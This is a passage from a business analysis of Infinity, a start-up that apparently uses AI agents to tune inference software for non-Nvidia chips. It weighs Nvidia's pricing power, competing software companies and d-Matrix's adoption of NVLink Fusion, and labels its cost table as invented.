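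| | GPU: share reached | GPU: effective cost | Rival: share reached | Rival: effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | $50,000 | 30% | $66,700 |
| Agents tune only the rival's software | 60% | $50,000 | 50% | $40,000 |
| Agents tune both | 70% | $42,900 | 50% | $40,000 |
| Agents tune both, and Nvidia cuts its price to $28,000 | 70% | $40,000 | 50% | $40,000 |

The percentages and the rival's price are invented, and the comparison leaves out power, buildings and the cost of switching. But it shows how better software could make an existing chip competitive without changing the hardware.

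Infinity has many chips to try this on. About 150 companies are developing more than 200 AI chip designs, according to Jon Peddie Research figures in Huxiu. Most of these companies can't afford a software team like Nvidia's. Running ten model architectures on 200 designs makes 2,000 combinations, and nobody will hire people to tune them all by hand.

Cheaper kernels would matter most to customers without large engineering teams. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, divides Nvidia's latest data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies, which are developing their own chips, and $47.5 billion from everyone else. The second group includes AI labs and "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI chips). Tunguz says this group builds no competing chips, but Huxiu reports that OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom.

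Revenue from the second group rose by 195% in a year, secwatch.observer reports, which implies growth of about 71% for the largest cloud companies. The buyers who depend most on ready-made software are the faster-growing part of Nvidia's business. A neocloud also can't easily move tenants whose programs are built on CUDA to another chip, even a cheaper one. An agent that adapts those programs in days would make the switch less risky.

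### Why Nvidia could keep its lead

The same agents can improve CUDA code, as in Infinity's own test on the H100. OpenAI has also used its models to speed up its inference software. Nvidia's mature kernels probably leave less room for improvement, but agents have more examples and better tools for CUDA. In the invented comparison, tuning the GPU's software too cuts the rival's advantage from 20% to about 7%.

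Nvidia could then close the remaining gap with a 7% price cut. Even without changing its software, it could match the rival by cutting its price 20% to $24,000. At the 75% margin given in Huxiu, a $30,000 chip costs $7,500 to make, so Nvidia would still have a 69% margin. Competition from better software might therefore reduce Nvidia's profits well before it reduced its market share. Customers would benefit either way, but Infinity's chipmaking partners might not sell more chips.

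Chipmakers can also run such agents themselves, as AMD does with GEAK. A chipmaker already has its own unreleased hardware, its design documents and the people who wrote them, while Infinity has to ask for all three. Infinity's advantage would have to come from tools and experience that carry over from one chip to the next. It has only one named partner, so it hasn't yet had much chance to show that its tools and experience carry over.

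The biggest buyers could also build their own software. Fortune (2026) described this risk for Sail, a start-up that runs long tasks for AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are building their own inference infrastructure, which could make Sail's service a commodity. A lab with its own coding agents could do the same to Infinity's product.

The open engines vLLM and SGLang already run on both Nvidia and AMD chips, so a customer who knows one of them can often change hardware without learning a new system. These engines still need kernels for each chip, so they could use Ignition's output instead of competing with it. But Infinity would then be supplying kernels for free software. A chipmaker might pay for them once, while the engine's maintainers would keep the relationship with users.

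Nvidia also has money to lend, and Tunguz says neoclouds need its balance sheet to finance their purchases. The customer group that includes them slipped from 45.3% to 44.1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter as Nvidia tightened its terms. That fall is too small to show a trend, but chip start-ups can rarely offer such financing.

### Other companies working on the problem

Inferact, founded by vLLM's maintainers, is relying on a general engine. According to SiliconANGLE, it plans to extend vLLM to more types of data-centre hardware and appears to be preparing a paid version that customers can use without running servers. vLLM's more than 2,000 contributors can share the work of supporting a new chip, but they have to keep one engine working for everybody. Ignition's single-model engines avoid that constraint.

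RadixArk has a similar plan for SGLang, an engine that runs on AMD chips as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia and AMD both invested in RadixArk's $100 million seed round, according to InforCapital, so Nvidia evidently doesn't see such an engine as purely a threat.

Modular, the company behind the kernel handbook, is trying to make the programming language portable. Engineers write kernels in its language, Mojo, and a compiler translates them for GPUs from several makers. This saves them from starting again for each chip, but a person or program still has to choose the tile sizes and memory layouts.

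Luminal's compiler tries mathematically equivalent ways of running a model on a given chip and keeps the fastest, according to *Luminal raises USD $25 million to cut AI inference costs* (Bacudo, 2026). Equivalent programs can require very different amounts of computation. For example, a program might have to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, A and B, by a vector v. Calculating (A × B) × v takes about 69 billion multiplications, while A × (B × v) takes about 34 million and gives the same result apart from rounding.

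Every step in such a search follows a rule that preserves the result, so the compiler's output needs less checking than code from an agent. But it can find only programs its rules can produce, while an agent can use methods the rules don't include. Luminal has raised $25 million in total and says its cloud service processes about 45 trillion tokens a month. It plans to process a large share of them on Amazon's Trainium chips.

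AutoInference, which has raised C$8 million, tunes settings without changing the kernels. Its software monitors a customer's traffic and uses a simulator of the customer's hardware to predict how different settings would perform. Agents then test the most promising ones, Nexithon Technologies reports. On Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, the company claims 24% to 46% more throughput than its own reproduction of results from InferenceX, the public benchmark. Infinity's 34% lead over vLLM is near the middle of that range. The tests aren't directly comparable, but a customer with a well-supported chip might get a similar gain from better settings while keeping its existing engine.

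Gimlet Labs plans to add Corsair cards to its cloud alongside GPUs and run each step of a model on the chip that suits it, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Gimlet Labs, d-Matrix Partner to Boost Agentic AI Inference Performance*. The GPUs, which Nvidia would still sell, would handle the steps that need the most arithmetic, and Corsair would handle those limited by memory or delay. Gimlet and d-Matrix claim this improves latency and throughput per watt by up to ten times over GPUs alone. The approach needs good kernels for both chips and software that decides where each step runs, so Gimlet could use code from Infinity.

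Infinigence, a Shanghai company, makes software that pools 16 types of chips, from makers including Huawei, AMD and Nvidia, so that they can train or run models together. It raised 2.3 billion yuan, about $344 million, in October, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Infinigence AI Pools 16 Chip Types Into One Machine* (2026).

Mixed training is difficult partly because the chips have to wait for one another. If one chip is three times as fast as another and each gets half the work, the fast one finishes in a third of the time and then sits idle, so the pair uses only half of its combined capacity. Giving the fast chip three-quarters of the work lets both finish at once. The software also has to deal with different number formats, memory sizes and communication libraries. Infinigence reports up to 97.6% utilization on mixed chips. This figure probably compares the pool's performance with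 what the same chips achieve separately. It is very unlikely to be a share of theoretical peak, since Infinity's 92% on matrix multiplication alone was already very high.

Infinigence also has a source of demand that Infinity lacks, because Chinese companies have limited access to Nvidia's best chips and have to use a mixture. In other countries, a customer who can buy enough GPUs usually doesn't need to combine 16 kinds of chip.

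Other companies in the same area also have funding. Marlowe has raised $277 million to match workloads to chips from makers other than Nvidia, and Daisytuner has €6 million for a compiler, according to Nexithon Technologies. Marlowe's funding is more than 18 times Infinity's seed round.

### d-Matrix joins Nvidia's platform

d-Matrix, Infinity's only named chip partner, moved closer to Nvidia in September 2026 by adopting NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own chips to Nvidia's equipment. d-Matrix will use it for Raptor, its next generation of accelerators.

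According to Nvidia, the agreement means d-Matrix will use Nvidia's rack design, and d-Matrix also plans to use its Vera processors, network cards and Ethernet switches. d-Matrix would supply the accelerators. The racks could work beside Nvidia's GPU systems, with each handling part of the same inference job.

Fast connections matter because software has to spread a large model over many SRAM-based chips, and no kernel that Ignition writes could make up for a slow link between them. With two exchanges per layer, as on Corsair, a model with 92 layers needs 184 exchanges per token. If each took 3 microseconds, communication alone would take 0.55 milliseconds per token and limit one user to about 1,800 tokens per second. NVIDIA says NVLink Fusion has a third of the delay of ordinary Ethernet. At 1 microsecond per exchange, the limit would rise to about 5,400 tokens per second.

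d-Matrix also avoids having to design and certify a rack of its own. Its chief executive, Sid Sheth, said the agreement gives customers a faster and less risky way to deploy its chips. A data centre that already has Nvidia racks can add Raptor without different power and cooling equipment.

Nvidia can now earn money from customers who choose another company's accelerator. Its NVLink Fusion partners include AWS and Intel, which also make AI chips. Nvidia's own products include Groq 3 LPX, another system for generating tokens quickly, so d-Matrix will use Nvidia's equipment to compete with an Nvidia product.

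The agreement makes it harder to describe Infinity as helping rivals break Nvidia's hold on AI. If Ignition makes Raptor attractive, Nvidia could lose some GPU sales but gain sales of processors, network cards and switches. It might also sell GPUs for systems that combine them with Raptor. Ignition would also have to work with NVLink on the new chip, possibly through software that Nvidia provides. Because d-Matrix would buy so much of each system from Nvidia, a competitor, Nvidia would have some influence over the final price and how many systems d-Matrix could deliver.
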